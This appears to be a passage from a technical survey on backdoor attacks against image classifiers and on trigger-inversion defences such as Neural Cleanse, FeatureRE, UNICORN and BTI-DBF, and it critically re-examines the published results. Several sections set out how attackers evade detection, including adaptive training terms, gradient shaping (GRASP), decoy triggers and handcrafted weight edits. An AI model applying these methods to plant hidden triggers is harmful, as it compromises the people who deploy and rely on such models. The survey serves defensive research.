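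Liu, Li and colleagues' own detector, TeCo, tests each image separately, so it does not depend on a pattern common to all triggered images. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, to an incoming image and gradually strengthens each one until the predicted label changes. For a clean image, the label tends to change at similar strengths across the corruptions. For a triggered image, the strengths vary more because the trigger may survive one corruption but not another. On ImageNet, TeCo detected ISSBA with AUCs of 0.922 and 0.980 for the two networks.

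An attacker can train against this detector too. When Liu, Li and colleagues added a term to ISSBA's training objective that made clean and triggered images respond similarly to corruption, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.868 to 0.591, and the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92%. The same approach did not work on traffic signs or CIFAR-100, where the AUC stayed above 0.9. This approach also requires the attacker to control the training, which removes ISSBA's main practical advantage.

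### Varying pixels, fixed functions

| Attack | What stays the same | What varies | Triggers moved between images | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISSBA | The encoder and the hidden string | The noise | Worked 23.3% of the time on ImageNet and 98.1% on faces | Lower index than BadNets with ResNet-18; higher on faces with VGG-16 |
| WaNet | The warping field | The pixel changes it causes | Not tested; other warps rarely worked | Missed it, but detected it without the noise mode |
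| LIRA | The trained noise generator | The noise | The objective does not penalise reuse | Doan and colleagues say LIRA bypasses existing defences |
| BppAttack | The colour-rounding rule | The rounding errors | Failure is a stated aim, but not tested | Missed it, but detected it after ordinary training |

All four attacks apply one trigger function to every image. Wang, Zhai and Ma likewise describe a trigger as a "universal input activity", of which a fixed pattern is a special case.

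A trigger function can be easier to find than a patch. On a 32 × 32 colour image, Neural Cleanse has to find more than 4,000 values for its mask and pattern. WaNet's warping field comes from a 4 × 4 grid with two shifts at each point, or 32 numbers. BppAttack's rounding rule has only one setting, the number of bits, so a defender who suspected it could try every lower colour depth on clean images and check whether predictions shifted to one label. Wang, Zhai and Ma acknowledge that a defence that checks colour depth could probably detect their attack. But the defender has to know what kind of function to look for. In ISSBA and LIRA the function is a neural network, and a defender has little hope of recovering its weights. It is more realistic to look for the effect that the network's outputs share inside the classifier.

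## Inversion methods that search for a transformation or a shared feature

Neural Cleanse misses the input-aware attack because no small pattern of pixels works on many images. But every triggered image still gets the same label, so the network must begin to treat these images alike somewhere between the pixels and the output. If this happens in the inner layers, a defender could search there for activations that triggered images share, or for a change to the image that produces those activations. Reese and colleagues name consistency in feature space as a condition for inversion, and sample-specific triggers may meet it even though their pixels vary.

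### Where different triggers could converge

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each label from the activations below it, and the image gets the label with the highest score. A successful attack therefore gives triggered images the same label, but does not guarantee that they share any earlier activations. A network could label a triggered cat "airplane" because of one set of activations and a triggered ship "airplane" because of another. Activations that lead to "airplane" also do not by themselves reveal a backdoor, since images of real airplanes get that label too. The defender needs to find a small set of activations that most triggered images share and that determines the label regardless of what else the image contains.

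The input-aware attack can produce a reusable signature in feature space even though each trigger works only on the picture it was made for. The network can compare trigger and picture in its early layers, and its later layers may then contain the same signal for every match. Copying those later activations to another picture would carry over the result of the match, even though copying the trigger's pixels would break it.

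Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, looked for such a signature in CIFAR-10 models with six different backdoors, including the input-aware attack and WaNet. They selected the 3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer that mattered most to the backdoor. The combined activation of these neurons was similar for most triggered images, while clean images did not show this pattern. Some similarity was expected because they chose the neurons for their effect on the backdoor. Combined activation is also a coarse measure, since two images can have the same total with different neurons active. The result fits the idea of a shared signature, but a better test is whether a defender can find one without having the trigger.

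### How FeatureRE searches

FeatureRE, the detection method that Wang, Mei and colleagues built on this observation, splits the network at the last convolutional layer. A(x) is the activations of image x at that layer, and B is the rest of the network, which turns activations into a label. The defender searches for a transformation F that changes the image and a mask m that selects some of the activations. F is a neural network, so it can change each image differently.

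The signature t is the average of the selected activations over the transformed images:

t = mean of m · A(F(x))

For a suspected target label y, the search then minimises the loss

ℓ(y, B((1 − m) · A(x) + m · t))

The expression inside B has the same form as the patch formula but replaces activations instead of pixels. It keeps most of a clean image's activations and overwrites the selected ones with the signature. The loss is small if the network then outputs label y.

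Without further limits this would be easy to achieve in any network, so the search has three constraints:

- The transformed image must stay close to the original. Otherwise, F could simply turn every picture into an airplane.
- The selected activations must be nearly constant across the transformed images, because a single average is only a meaningful signature if the images agree on it.
- The mask may cover at most 5% of the activations. In a layer with 8,192 of them, that is about 410.

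In a hypothetical example, a layer has 100 activations. For all the transformed images, the activation at position 12 is near 6 and the one at position 40 is near 0, while the rest vary with the picture. The mask selects those two positions, and the signature is their values, 6 and 0. The defender then takes clean pictures of cats, ships and trucks, replaces the two activations in each with the signature, and runs the rest of the network. If the network classifies nearly all the pictures as "airplane", the two activations override all the others.

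FeatureRE alternately improves the transformation and the mask for up to 400 rounds, and repeats this for different labels. It flags the model if the signature changes the label of more than 80% of the clean images. It uses a separate check to rule out patterns that arose naturally.

The 80% test inserts the signature into the inner activations and does not require the model to assign the target label to the transformed image F(x). FeatureRE can therefore flag a model as backdoored even if the search has not produced any image that would work as an attack.

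### Detection of input-aware and hidden-message models

Wang, Mei and colleagues trained 20 input-aware models and 20 clean ones on CIFAR-10 and gave each detector ten clean images per class. FeatureRE classified 95% of the models correctly, compared with 58% for ABS, 55% for K-arm and 50% for TABOR. Half the models were clean, so a detector that labelled every model clean would also score 50%. FeatureRE found 19 of the 20 backdoors, with one false alarm, while ABS found three and K-arm two. On BadNets, K-arm was more accurate than FeatureRE (100% against 98%), so FeatureRE's advantage was limited to the more complicated triggers.

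This is the best evidence that non-reusable triggers share a signature. In 19 models, one fixed set of activations overrode the content of most clean images, which no fixed pattern of pixels could do. The result also held on four other network designs, where accuracy on input-aware models was 90% to 95%.

There is much less evidence on ISSBA, the hidden-message attack. On 200 classes of ImageNet, FeatureRE recognised four of five backdoored models and all five clean ones. Its accuracy was therefore 90%, but with only ten models, one more mistake would have lowered it to 80%.

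Accuracy also depends on where the defender splits the network. When Wang, Mei and colleagues split input-aware models at the ninth convolutional layer, accuracy was 85%, and it rose to 95% when they split at the last. One would expect this increase if triggers converge gradually, but it amounts to only four models out of 40. The search took about nine minutes per model on CIFAR-10 and two and a half hours on ImageNet. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than ten clean images per class.

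### Repair by reversing the signature

FeatureRE repairs the network without retraining. Whenever the network processes an image, the defender reverses the sign of the activations selected by the mask, so 6 becomes −6. The trigger can then no longer produce the signature. The other activations, at least 95% of the total, don't change, so ordinary images should be largely unaffected.

Wang, Mei and colleagues compared this on input-aware models with two general repair methods, NAD and I-BAU, again with ten clean images per class.

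| Defence | Benign accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.62% | 92.44% |
| NAD | 84.03% | 34.00% |
| I-BAU | 86.88% | 10.33% |
| FeatureRE | 91.43% | 0.38% |

This ASR was measured with the attacker's own triggers, so the signature was close enough to the real one to disable them. But the mask had to be large enough. In a test on WaNet, the ASR was still 57.75% when the mask could cover only 1% of the activations.

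A hundred images is very little data for methods that retrain the network, so the comparison favours FeatureRE. Wang, Mei and colleagues also do not report how many triggered images the repaired network classified correctly, and they did not test FeatureRE on ISSBA. For the input-aware attack, though, the defender needed only the activations that the triggers had in common, so the result contradicts the claim that a sample-specific trigger makes repair difficult.

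### UNICORN and a change of representation

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, returned to the mask and pattern but looked for them in a different representation of the image:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t)

Here φ converts the image into the new representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary patch formula. If φ instead describes the image as a sum of ripples of different widths, an attacker could set one ripple to a fixed strength. The resulting change in pixels would spread over the whole image and depend on how strong that ripple already was in each picture. In the new representation, the trigger would still be a single constant value at a single position.

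The defender doesn't know which representation the attacker used, so while UNICORN searches for m and t, it also trains one network to convert images into a new representation and another to convert them back. An image that goes through both networks must come out nearly unchanged. The mask may cover up to about 10% of the new representation, and the final image must look similar to the original.

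The last constraint serves the same purpose as FeatureRE's signature. The search takes a small set of inner activations from a transformed image and combines them with the remaining activations of a different, clean image. The combination must still lead to the target label. In one CIFAR-10 model, the recovered WaNet trigger worked on 85.93% of images with this constraint and 58.82% without it.

UNICORN passes a stricter test than FeatureRE. Wang, Mei and colleagues applied the recovered change to images that the search had not used and ran those images through the whole network. The recovered triggers had these success rates in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10.

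| Attack | Neural Cleanse | K-arm | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 92.40% | 89.47% | 99.61% |
| WaNet | 61.90% | 62.50% | 99.95% |
| BppAttack | 55.83% | 59.84% | 99.33% |

The recovered triggers succeeded at least 84% of the time for WaNet and at least 82% for BppAttack across eleven combinations of network and dataset. Both attacks apply one rule to every image, so they suit a method that assumes a fixed trigger in some representation. Wang, Mei and colleagues did not test the input-aware attack or ISSBA, where the rule is a neural network.

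### BTI-DBF and the features of clean images

FeatureRE and UNICORN both try to identify the backdoor's features directly. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, start from the other side, because the defender has clean images but no triggered ones. Their method, BTI-DBF, first looks for the activations that the network needs in order to classify clean images correctly. It trains a mask m to minimise

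ℓ(y, B(m · A(x))) − ℓ(y, B((1 − m) · A(x)))

where y is now the image's true label. The first term is small if the selected activations are enough for a correct prediction. The second, which the search tries to make large, is the error when the network has only the rest. BTI-DBF treats those leftover activations as the ones a backdoor might use.

It then trains a generator to make slight changes to the images that preserve the benign activations and change the remaining ones as much as possible. BTI-DBF doesn't assume that the trigger is a mask and a pattern, in pixels or anywhere else. It also doesn't have to search each class separately, since neither step uses a target label. To repair the model, the defender alternates between retraining it on the generated images with their correct labels and running further rounds of inversion.

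In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a flaw in the first step of BTI-DBF. Nothing limits the size of the mask, so the search can reduce the loss by selecting nearly all the activations as benign, which leaves almost none for the generator to use. On CIFAR-10, the original BTI-DBF flagged 19 of 20 input-aware models but only 5 of 20 BadNets models and none of 20 with a blended trigger. Adding a penalty on the mask's size raised these numbers to 20, 18 and 20, respectively.

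### An independent comparison on input-aware models

Xu, Liu and colleagues also compared several detectors on three kinds of network, using 20 models of each kind per attack. Their own detector, BAN, slightly alters the weights so that the network makes more mistakes on clean images, then checks whether the mistakes favour one label. Mistakes in a backdoored network tend to favour one label because the altered weights activate the route that the trigger normally uses. BAN does not reconstruct the trigger. The numbers below are totals over the three networks.

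| Detector | Input-aware models flagged (of 60) | BadNets models flagged (of 60) | Clean models flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 37 | 46 | 10 |
| UNICORN | 44 | 49 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF with size penalty | 54 | 53 | 9 |
| BAN | 59 | 59 | 0 |

Neural Cleanse failed completely, which confirms what Nguyen and Tran had reported. The other methods found most of the same backdoors, so the input-aware attack resists a search for pixels much better than a search in feature space.

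However, FeatureRE did noticeably worse here than in its original tests. On VGG16, it flagged 8 of 20 input-aware models and 3 of 20 clean ones as backdoored, for an accuracy of 62.5%. Wang, Mei and colleagues had reported 90% for the same kind of network. Xu, Liu and colleagues had an interest in showing that earlier methods fall short, but the gap is large enough to suggest that FeatureRE's performance depends heavily on its settings or on how the attacker trained the model. UNICORN's score also calls for some caution because it flagged a third of the clean models.

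They attribute the pattern to WaNet, BppAttack and the input-aware attack leaving more prominent features in the network than BadNets does. To measure this, they separated benign from leftover activations and calculated the network's error when it used only the leftover ones. The error was 0.26 for BadNets and 2.25 for the input-aware attack. However, a network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have an error of 2.30, and the mask had left only about 4% of the input-aware model's activations. The high error could mean that those activations point to the wrong label, or just that they contain very little information, so the detection results are better evidence.

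Xu, Liu and colleagues also tried to repair ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10. The table gives the ASR after each method, including ordinary fine-tuning on clean images.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.41% | 87.81% | 99.79% | 13.12% |
| Blended attack | 100% | 99.99% | 39.28% | 100% |
| WaNet | 99.37% | 1.10% | 0.03% | 4.89% |
| Input-aware attack | 97.88% | 0.46% | 0.00% | 1.59% |
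| BppAttack | 99.93% | 4.46% | 98.13% | 2.73% |

All three methods repaired the input-aware model, but most attempts to remove the two fixed triggers failed. This is the opposite of what should happen if sample-specific triggers are harder to remove. FeatureRE's original repair result is also less significant, because plain fine-tuning did nearly as well without inverting the trigger once the defender had more than a few clean images.

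Repair reduced benign accuracy more on larger images. On 200 classes of ImageNet, BTI-DBF reduced the input-aware attack's ASR from 99.75% to 1.24%, but benign accuracy fell from 76.72% to 64.33%. Fine-tuning brought the ASR to 0.42% and left benign accuracy at 69.91%.

FeatureRE's repair also depends on the attack having a single target label. In the all-to-all version of the input-aware attack, where the wrong label depends on the true class, FeatureRE left an ASR of 91.20%. BTI-DBF and plain fine-tuning each reduced the ASR to 3.72%. Xu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that FeatureRE was not designed for this case, and they ran it with one target label.

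### Inversion from a single image

SmoothInv (Sun and Kolter, 2023) can recover a trigger from only one clean image. It searches using a smoothed version of the classifier to avoid settling on adversarial noise. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of the image, cleans each copy with a denoising network, and combines the predictions. Tiny adversarial changes get lost in the random noise, so the search has to rely on stronger features, such as an attacker's patch.

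SmoothInv seems well suited to sample-specific triggers because its search never needs a pattern that works on several images at once, but confirming the result is difficult. Sun and Kolter report success rates close to 100% for patterns recovered from backdoored ImageNet classifiers. A pattern can reach that rate only if it works on images other than the one it came from, so these results concern reusable triggers. A correctly recovered input-aware trigger would fail the same test. SmoothInv might still help with such triggers if the defender compared the activations that several recovered patterns produce instead of applying each pattern to other images, though this would be a different method.

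### Training the network to hide its signature

An attacker who knows how FeatureRE works can try to prevent the backdoor from forming a clear signature. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the attacker's training objective that discourages the network from giving similar outputs when the same backdoor activations are combined with activations from different images. The term is meant to make the backdoor and the image's ordinary content interfere with each other.

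| Training | Benign accuracy | ASR | FeatureRE's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BadNets | 94.34% | 99.98% | 98% |
| With the added term | 87.36% | 93.67% | 65% |

The attack largely worked, since 65% is not far above guessing. But it lowered benign accuracy by 7 percentage points and ASR by 6, and a customer who checks accuracy before accepting a model might notice the drop. Wang, Mei and colleagues argue that some such loss is unavoidable, because if backdoor features mix with ordinary ones, either the picture will sometimes stop the trigger from working or the backdoor will sometimes interfere with the classification of clean images.

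A single adaptive attack cannot establish this. Wang, Mei and colleagues measured the trade-off for only one added term, which they designed themselves, and a more determined attacker might find one with a smaller trade-off. They also compared the attack only with BadNets, so the experiment doesn't show whether a sample-specific trigger would make the signature easier or harder to hide.

Other attacks seem to be better hidden in feature space. *BAN* discusses SSDT, whose triggers vary between images and work only on images from certain classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues report that SSDT's backdoor features lie close to benign ones, which hinders methods that try to separate the two. Either property could explain this closeness. The class restriction is a plausible reason because it makes the network use the image's class as well as the trigger.

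*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) compares a wider range of attacks by the same kind of separation. WaNet, BppAttack and the input-aware attack again had prominent backdoor features, and they were easier to defend against than attacks with less prominent features, such as Adap-Blend. Adap-Blend uses one fixed picture as its trigger but shows the network only a random half of it during training. Varying the trigger from image to image is therefore not the best protection against this kind of search.

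*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) measures how similar triggered images are to genuine images of the target class at different depths of the network. For most attacks, the similarity is lower in the deeper layers, which means that the trigger reaches the target label through features that differ from those of genuine images. The input-aware attack and BppAttack are exceptions. Their triggers may work partly through features that genuine images of the target class also have, and those features would be harder for a defender to recognise as a backdoor.

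### A working substitute or the original trigger

Like the patches that Neural Cleanse recovers, UNICORN's triggers can work without matching the original. In one CIFAR-10 model with the BppAttack backdoor, the recovered trigger worked on 95.89% of images, but the inner activations it produced had a similarity of only 0.69 to those of the real trigger, where 1 is a perfect match. For a fixed patch, the similarity was 0.88. Wang, Mei and colleagues explain this much as Neural Cleanse's developers do, saying that the network also responds to changes that resemble the attacker's.

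The difference appears to be greater for the input-aware attack. Xu, Huang and colleagues plotted the features of real triggered images and of images that FeatureRE and UNICORN had generated from the same kind of model, and the two groups were clearly separate. FeatureRE can still detect and repair these models because both steps use the mask and the inner activations, and neither needs a realistic triggered image.

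Cleaning the trigger out of incoming images requires a more accurate reconstruction of it than detection or repair does, because the defender must know what to remove. In *REFINE* (2025), BTI-DBF recovered a BadNets patch well enough to clean the images, but its reconstruction of a blended trigger, which is also fixed, was very different from the original, and the cleaning worked poorly. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports a more complete failure with a faint pattern that covers the whole image. The images BTI-DBF generated did not favour any label, so it had not found even a substitute trigger.

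It is still unclear whether newer inversion methods can recover the original function. *InverTune* (2025) extends inversion to models that link images with text, and searches the space in which the model represents both. Like earlier methods, it uses a mask and a pattern, and it claims these can reconstruct even changes to the whole image. But for a non-reusable trigger, a single pattern could at best be a substitute that happens to produce the same features.

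Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that substitute triggers are common and that this makes backdoors harder to remove. They describe the backdoor as a direction in feature space, which they calculate by subtracting the average activations of clean images from those of triggered images. In a BadNets model trained on CIFAR-10, moving the activations of clean images along this direction raised the average probability of the target label from about 7% to nearly 100%. They then searched for small changes to each image that produced the target label and moved its activations in this direction.

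On input-aware models trained on CIFAR-10, these alternative triggers succeeded 92.36% of the time with ResNet18 and 97.98% with VGG-19, slightly more often than the attacker's own triggers. On Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes, their success rates were only 63.44% and 70.82%, although the original triggers worked on more than 94% of images.

The alternative triggers also survived repair. Abad and colleagues tested four attacks on CIFAR-10. After the BAN defence, the original triggers worked on 8–21% of images and the alternative ones on 74–87%. After NAD, the ranges were 7–10% and 63–85%, respectively. If these figures reflect what is left of the backdoor, a low attack success rate for the original trigger greatly overstates how well the repair worked.

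But Abad and colleagues compute each alternative trigger separately for its image and allow every pixel to change by up to 32 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner's results suggest that changes of that size can usually push an ordinary network to any label. Movement along the backdoor direction does not rule out this explanation, because the search rewards such movement. Abad and colleagues check that the attacker's triggers fail on clean models, but they report no such check for the alternative triggers. Without it, some or all of the remaining success could come from the ordinary weakness of neural networks to adversarial changes.

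They recognise that a single alternative trigger that worked on many images would be stronger evidence, but leave the search for one to future work. For an input-aware model, this trigger would be a fixed pattern that activates a backdoor designed not to respond to fixed patterns. Neural Cleanse has failed to find a small pattern of this kind, but a larger one that reproduces the shared signature might exist.

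## Fixed triggers that also defeat inversion

Some attackers have hidden an ordinary fixed patch from Neural Cleanse and its successors. A sample-specific attack that escapes the same methods may therefore succeed because of a property it shares with these fixed triggers. One candidate is precision, meaning how closely a pattern has to match the trigger before the network responds.

### Why rough copies of a trigger work

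The patches that Neural Cleanse recovers differ from the attacker's in size and colour, yet they work almost as well. *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) argues that inversion depends on the network's tolerance for such inexact triggers. After ordinary poisoning, the network gives the target label to the trigger and to a wide range of similar patterns. The loss therefore starts to fall while the search is still some distance from the trigger, and gradient descent can follow that slope. If only the exact patch worked, the loss would be almost flat except for a narrow hole at the trigger. The search would rarely start near the hole, and a large step could jump over it.

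Zhu and colleagues describe this in terms of the change rate, which is how quickly the network's output changes as an image moves away from a triggered one. Formally, it is the largest value of

‖f(x₂) − f(x₁)‖ / ‖x₂ − x₁‖

over all pairs of images x₁ and x₂ close to the triggered image. In their experiments they measure a related quantity, the trigger effective radius. This is the size of the smallest disturbance to the trigger's pixels that makes the network change its prediction, averaged over many triggered images. A large radius means that rough copies of the trigger work. A small radius means that the output changes steeply around the trigger.

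Among ten attacks on CIFAR-10, including BadNets, WaNet and LIRA, those with a larger radius were generally easier to detect. The radius accounted for 60% of the variation in Neural Cleanse's AUC, which measured how well it distinguished ten backdoored models from ten clean ones trained for each attack.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the radius depends on the trigger's size. The disturbance can alter only the pixels the trigger covers, so a much smaller disturbance may be enough for a trigger that covers the whole image than for a patch, just as a tiny adversarial change can fool a clean network. WaNet and LIRA may have a small radius partly for this reason. A fairer test keeps the trigger the same and changes only the network's tolerance for rough copies of it.

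### How GRASP narrows the range

GRASP, short for gradient shaping, does this by adding a second kind of image to the poisoned data. These images also contain the trigger, but with random noise added only to its pixels, and they keep their true labels. For example, a cat with the exact patch is labeled "airplane", while a cat with a slightly noisy patch is labeled "cat". To fit both, the network has to learn to distinguish the exact trigger from noisy copies. One noisy image for every ten ordinary poisoned ones was enough, and adding more did not reduce the radius further.

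GRASP is a method for planting a trigger, so an attacker can combine it with almost any trigger design. It requires only data poisoning, unlike the near-miss training in the input-aware attack and WaNet.

Zhu and colleagues support the method with two theoretical arguments. One concerns the search. They reduce it to a single dimension, where the loss is a chain of straight segments with a valley at the trigger, and the optimiser starts at a random point. They assume that its steps are too short to carry it out of the valley once it is inside. Suppose the valley takes up a share w of the line, and each step from outside has a probability p of landing in it. The probability that the optimiser has reached the valley after n steps is then

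1 − (1 − w)(1 − p)ⁿ

(The published formula has (4 − p)ⁿ instead, which soon makes the probability negative, but the reasoning leads to the version above.) If w is 10% and p is 1%, the optimiser has a 67% chance of reaching the valley within 100 steps. If the valley is a tenth as wide and p shrinks in proportion, the chance falls to 10%. A real search has thousands of dimensions, so these figures illustrate the argument but don't predict how often Neural Cleanse will fail.

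The other argument explains why noisy copies make the slope steeper. Suppose the trigger moves an image by a distance of 10, and the noise moves the triggered image by a distance of 2. In ordinary poisoning, the network's score for the target label has to fall from about 1 to about 0 between the triggered image and the clean one, an average slope of 0.1. With GRASP, it has to make the same fall on the way to the noisy copy, an average slope of 0.5. The argument works as long as the noise is, on average, smaller than the change the trigger makes. (The abstract of *Gradient Shaping* says that GRASP reduces the change rate, but the analysis shows that it raises it.)

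This gives only the minimum slope that each set of training images requires. A network trained on ordinary poisoned data could be just as steep. Zhu and colleagues therefore also measured the radius before and after adding GRASP, and found that it shrank.

### GRASP against four inversion methods

Zhu and colleagues tested GRASP against Neural Cleanse, TABOR, K-arm and the optimiser of Tao and colleagues. The table shows the results for a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, with ordinary poisoning first in each cell and GRASP second.

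| Inversion method | Detection (AUC) | Fall in ASR after retraining with the recovered pattern | ASR of the recovered pattern on a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.80 → 0.55 | 80.1 → 2.2 points | 0.05% → 88.8% |
| TABOR | 0.84 → 0.56 | 97.5 → 1.5 points | 0.04% → 88.2% |
| K-arm | 0.85 → 0.60 | 94.6 → 22.5 points | 0.03% → 49.3% |
| Tao and colleagues' optimiser | 0.92 → 0.80 | 96.2 → 58.6 points | 0.07% → 12.2% |

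Neural Cleanse could hardly tell models backdoored with GRASP from clean ones, and retraining with the pattern it recovered did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. The attacker's patch still worked on 87.2% of images afterwards, compared with 11.1% for ordinary BadNets.

Neural Cleanse probably failed because it found a natural shortcut that no attacker had planted. The pattern it recovered from a GRASP model also worked on 88.8% of images in a clean model (last column). Lukas and Kerschbaum had seen the same failure when their search settled on an airplane-like pattern. GRASP seems to make this failure much more common, because the planted trigger becomes harder for the search to reach than the natural shortcuts around it.

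Tao and colleagues' optimiser did much better than the others. Its recovered patterns rarely worked on clean models, and retraining with them cut the backdoor's success rate by more than half, although they barely overlapped with the attacker's patch. A better optimiser can partly overcome GRASP, which fits the idea that GRASP makes a working trigger harder to find without eliminating it.

A defender might also try smaller steps, since large ones can jump over a narrow valley. Zhu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 with three optimisers and a range of step sizes, the smallest a tenth of the usual minimum, but the AUC was only about 0.55. They do not report searching from many more starting points, though their argument suggests this would help.

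The exact detection scores call for some caution because it is unclear how many models each one represents. Zhu and colleagues describe 24 backdoored models for each attack, spread over three datasets and four network designs, or two per combination. But an AUC based on two backdoored and two clean models could not be a value such as 0.547. Neural Cleanse also did worse on ordinary BadNets here than in Xu, Liu and colleagues' comparison, where it found nearly all the backdoors. Still, it is fairly clear that GRASP lowers the scores, since they fell on all three datasets for all seven attacks that Zhu and colleagues combined with it.

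They also claim that GRASP defeats all known gradient-based inversion methods, but the four they tested all search for a pattern of pixels. FeatureRE and UNICORN, which constrain their search with the network's inner activations, might still find a GRASP backdoor, because a network that responds only to the exact patch may produce the same pattern of activations whenever that patch appears.

GRASP had little effect on removal methods that don't use the trigger. Zhu and colleagues added it to DEFEAT, an attack with faint triggers that already resisted these methods. On CIFAR-10, adding GRASP changed the ASR from 81.4% to 83.2% after Fine-Pruning, and from 79.2% to 79.6% after Neural Attention Distillation. An attacker can therefore make a trigger harder to invert without making it much harder to remove by other means.

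The attacker cannot narrow the range indefinitely. If the trigger becomes more fragile than the features of ordinary objects, a defender can disable it by adding faint noise to every incoming image, which leaves most clean predictions unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an ordinary BadNets trigger tolerates far more noise than the features of the main task do, so an attacker can narrow the range considerably before reaching this limit. Their GRASP patch also survived JPEG compression and changes in brightness about as well as the ordinary patch.

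### Near misses in the input-aware attack

GRASP and the input-aware attack's cross-trigger mode both train the network on images that carry a trigger that is wrong in some way but keep their true labels. In each case, Neural Cleanse detected the version trained without these examples far more easily. WaNet's noise mode and BppAttack's adversarial examples follow the same pattern.

Precision could therefore explain all of these results, including the one that seemed to be the best evidence for non-reusability. If so, the cross-trigger mode hides the backdoor because the network comes to respond only to precise triggers, and each image needing its own trigger is secondary. This connection is an inference, because Zhu and colleagues do not discuss the cross-trigger mode and did not include the input-aware attack among the ten they studied. It could be tested directly by measuring the radius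 of input-aware triggers in models trained with and without the cross-trigger mode.

Precision may not be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues' argument about steepness depends on training with wrong triggers that are close to the correct one. GRASP creates these by adding a little noise, and WaNet does something similar by altering its warping field. In the input-aware attack, however, the diversity loss pushes the triggers for different images apart, so another image's trigger may be far from the correct one. The network could learn to reject distant patterns and still accept small variations on the correct trigger. Nguyen and Tran's smoothing test suggests that it does, since blurring the image and its trigger together did not stop the attack.

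The other reason is that the two attacks leave the defender with different problems. In a GRASP model, the attacker's patch is a small pattern that works on nearly every image. Neural Cleanse fails to find it, but a perfect search would. In an input-aware model, each of the attacker's triggers fails on most other images, so even a perfect search might find no small pattern that works on all images. Precision may be enough to defeat Neural Cleanse, but non-reusability may also protect against much better searches for pixel patterns.

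### Other ways to hide a fixed trigger

A plain square can escape Neural Cleanse if it is large enough, as the method's developers found. An attacker can also skip poisoning and edit the weights of a finished model directly, as Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) do in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They look for neurons that contribute little to ordinary predictions, strengthen their response to the trigger, and connect them to the target label. They argue that poisoning often has side effects on the network that a defender can exploit, and that an attacker can avoid these by setting the weights directly. On four datasets, their backdoors had an ASR of at least 96% and reduced accuracy by less than 3%. Several of the triggers were ordinary 4 × 4 squares, the kind of patch that inversion usually recovers.

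Hong and colleagues report that these backdoors evade many detection and removal methods, and argue that an attacker who knows a defence can adjust the weights to get around it. If so, the trigger's appearance matters less than how the attacker builds the backdoor into the network. However, the attack requires full access to the model, so the results do not apply to attackers who can only poison the data.

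A fixed patch can also work on only some images. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a horizontal class backdoor, in which the trigger works only if the image also has some feature that is irrelevant to the classifier's task. A face recognition model might misidentify anyone who wears certain sunglasses while smiling, but recognise the same person correctly when they wear the sunglasses with a neutral expression. In another example, an object detector overlooks a person in a particular blue T-shirt, but only when it is raining.

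Earlier attacks had limited a trigger to certain classes, such as particular people in a face recognition model. Ma and colleagues instead divided the images within each class. They tested eleven defences, including Neural Cleanse, ABS, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, and report that all of them failed. They used a white square in a fixed position, the easiest kind of trigger to detect, so that a clever trigger design could not explain the evasion.

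Neural Cleanse probably fails here because it searches for a pattern that works on more than 99% of the clean images. If only a third of the faces are smiling, the square alone works on only that third, and the search has to add many more pixels to change how the rest are classified. The backdoor resembles the input-aware attack in that whether the trigger works depends on the image. But the same square works on every image with the right feature, so a defender who guessed the feature could run the search on smiling faces alone and might recover the patch. Sorting images into groups would not help in the same way against a trigger that works on only one image.

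In *SGBA*, by He, Shen and colleagues (2021), the attacker recovers the natural pattern for each class from a clean model and trains the backdoored model to respond to these patterns. When the defender searches for a trigger for the target label, the search should find that class's natural pattern instead of the backdoor trigger. This pattern looks no more suspicious than those for the other classes.

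The real trigger consists of two separate patches, and the backdoor responds only when both are present. The attacker places them so that the decoy's area cannot cover both. Requiring both patches should hinder gradient descent even without a decoy, because finding only one barely lowers the loss. Images with only one patch closely resemble triggered images but don't activate the backdoor, much like GRASP's noisy copies.

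He and colleagues report that the average detection rate fell from over 90% for BadNets to under 10%, while the trigger still worked on any image. They also limit the spread of the model's weights to that of a clean model, to evade detectors that learn from example models. The average covers both kinds of detector, so it does not show how much of the drop came from the decoy alone.

### Triggers that change after training

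*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) poisons the training data with a single trigger, then attacks the finished model with a family of related patterns that were not in the training data. The attacker uses a substitute model to choose a training trigger that moves images into a compact region of feature space, well inside the target class, and then keeps the variants that move images into the same region.

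With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the training trigger worked on 99.5% of images and the unseen family on 97.1%. Random variants from the permitted range worked on 75.0%. Choosing random variants by their effect on the substitute model's features raised this to 93.5%. Variants outside the permitted range worked on 10.1%. A variant's success therefore depended mainly on whether the network represented it similarly to the original trigger.

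Lilith makes a backdoor respond to patterns that look different from the trigger. This is in a sense the reverse of GRASP, which keeps a backdoor from responding to patterns that look almost like the trigger. The random variants also illustrate Zhu and colleagues' point that a network trained on one trigger can respond to many others. However, the attacker designed the training trigger to have this effect, and most other attacks Feng and colleagues tested lost more of their effectiveness when the trigger changed.

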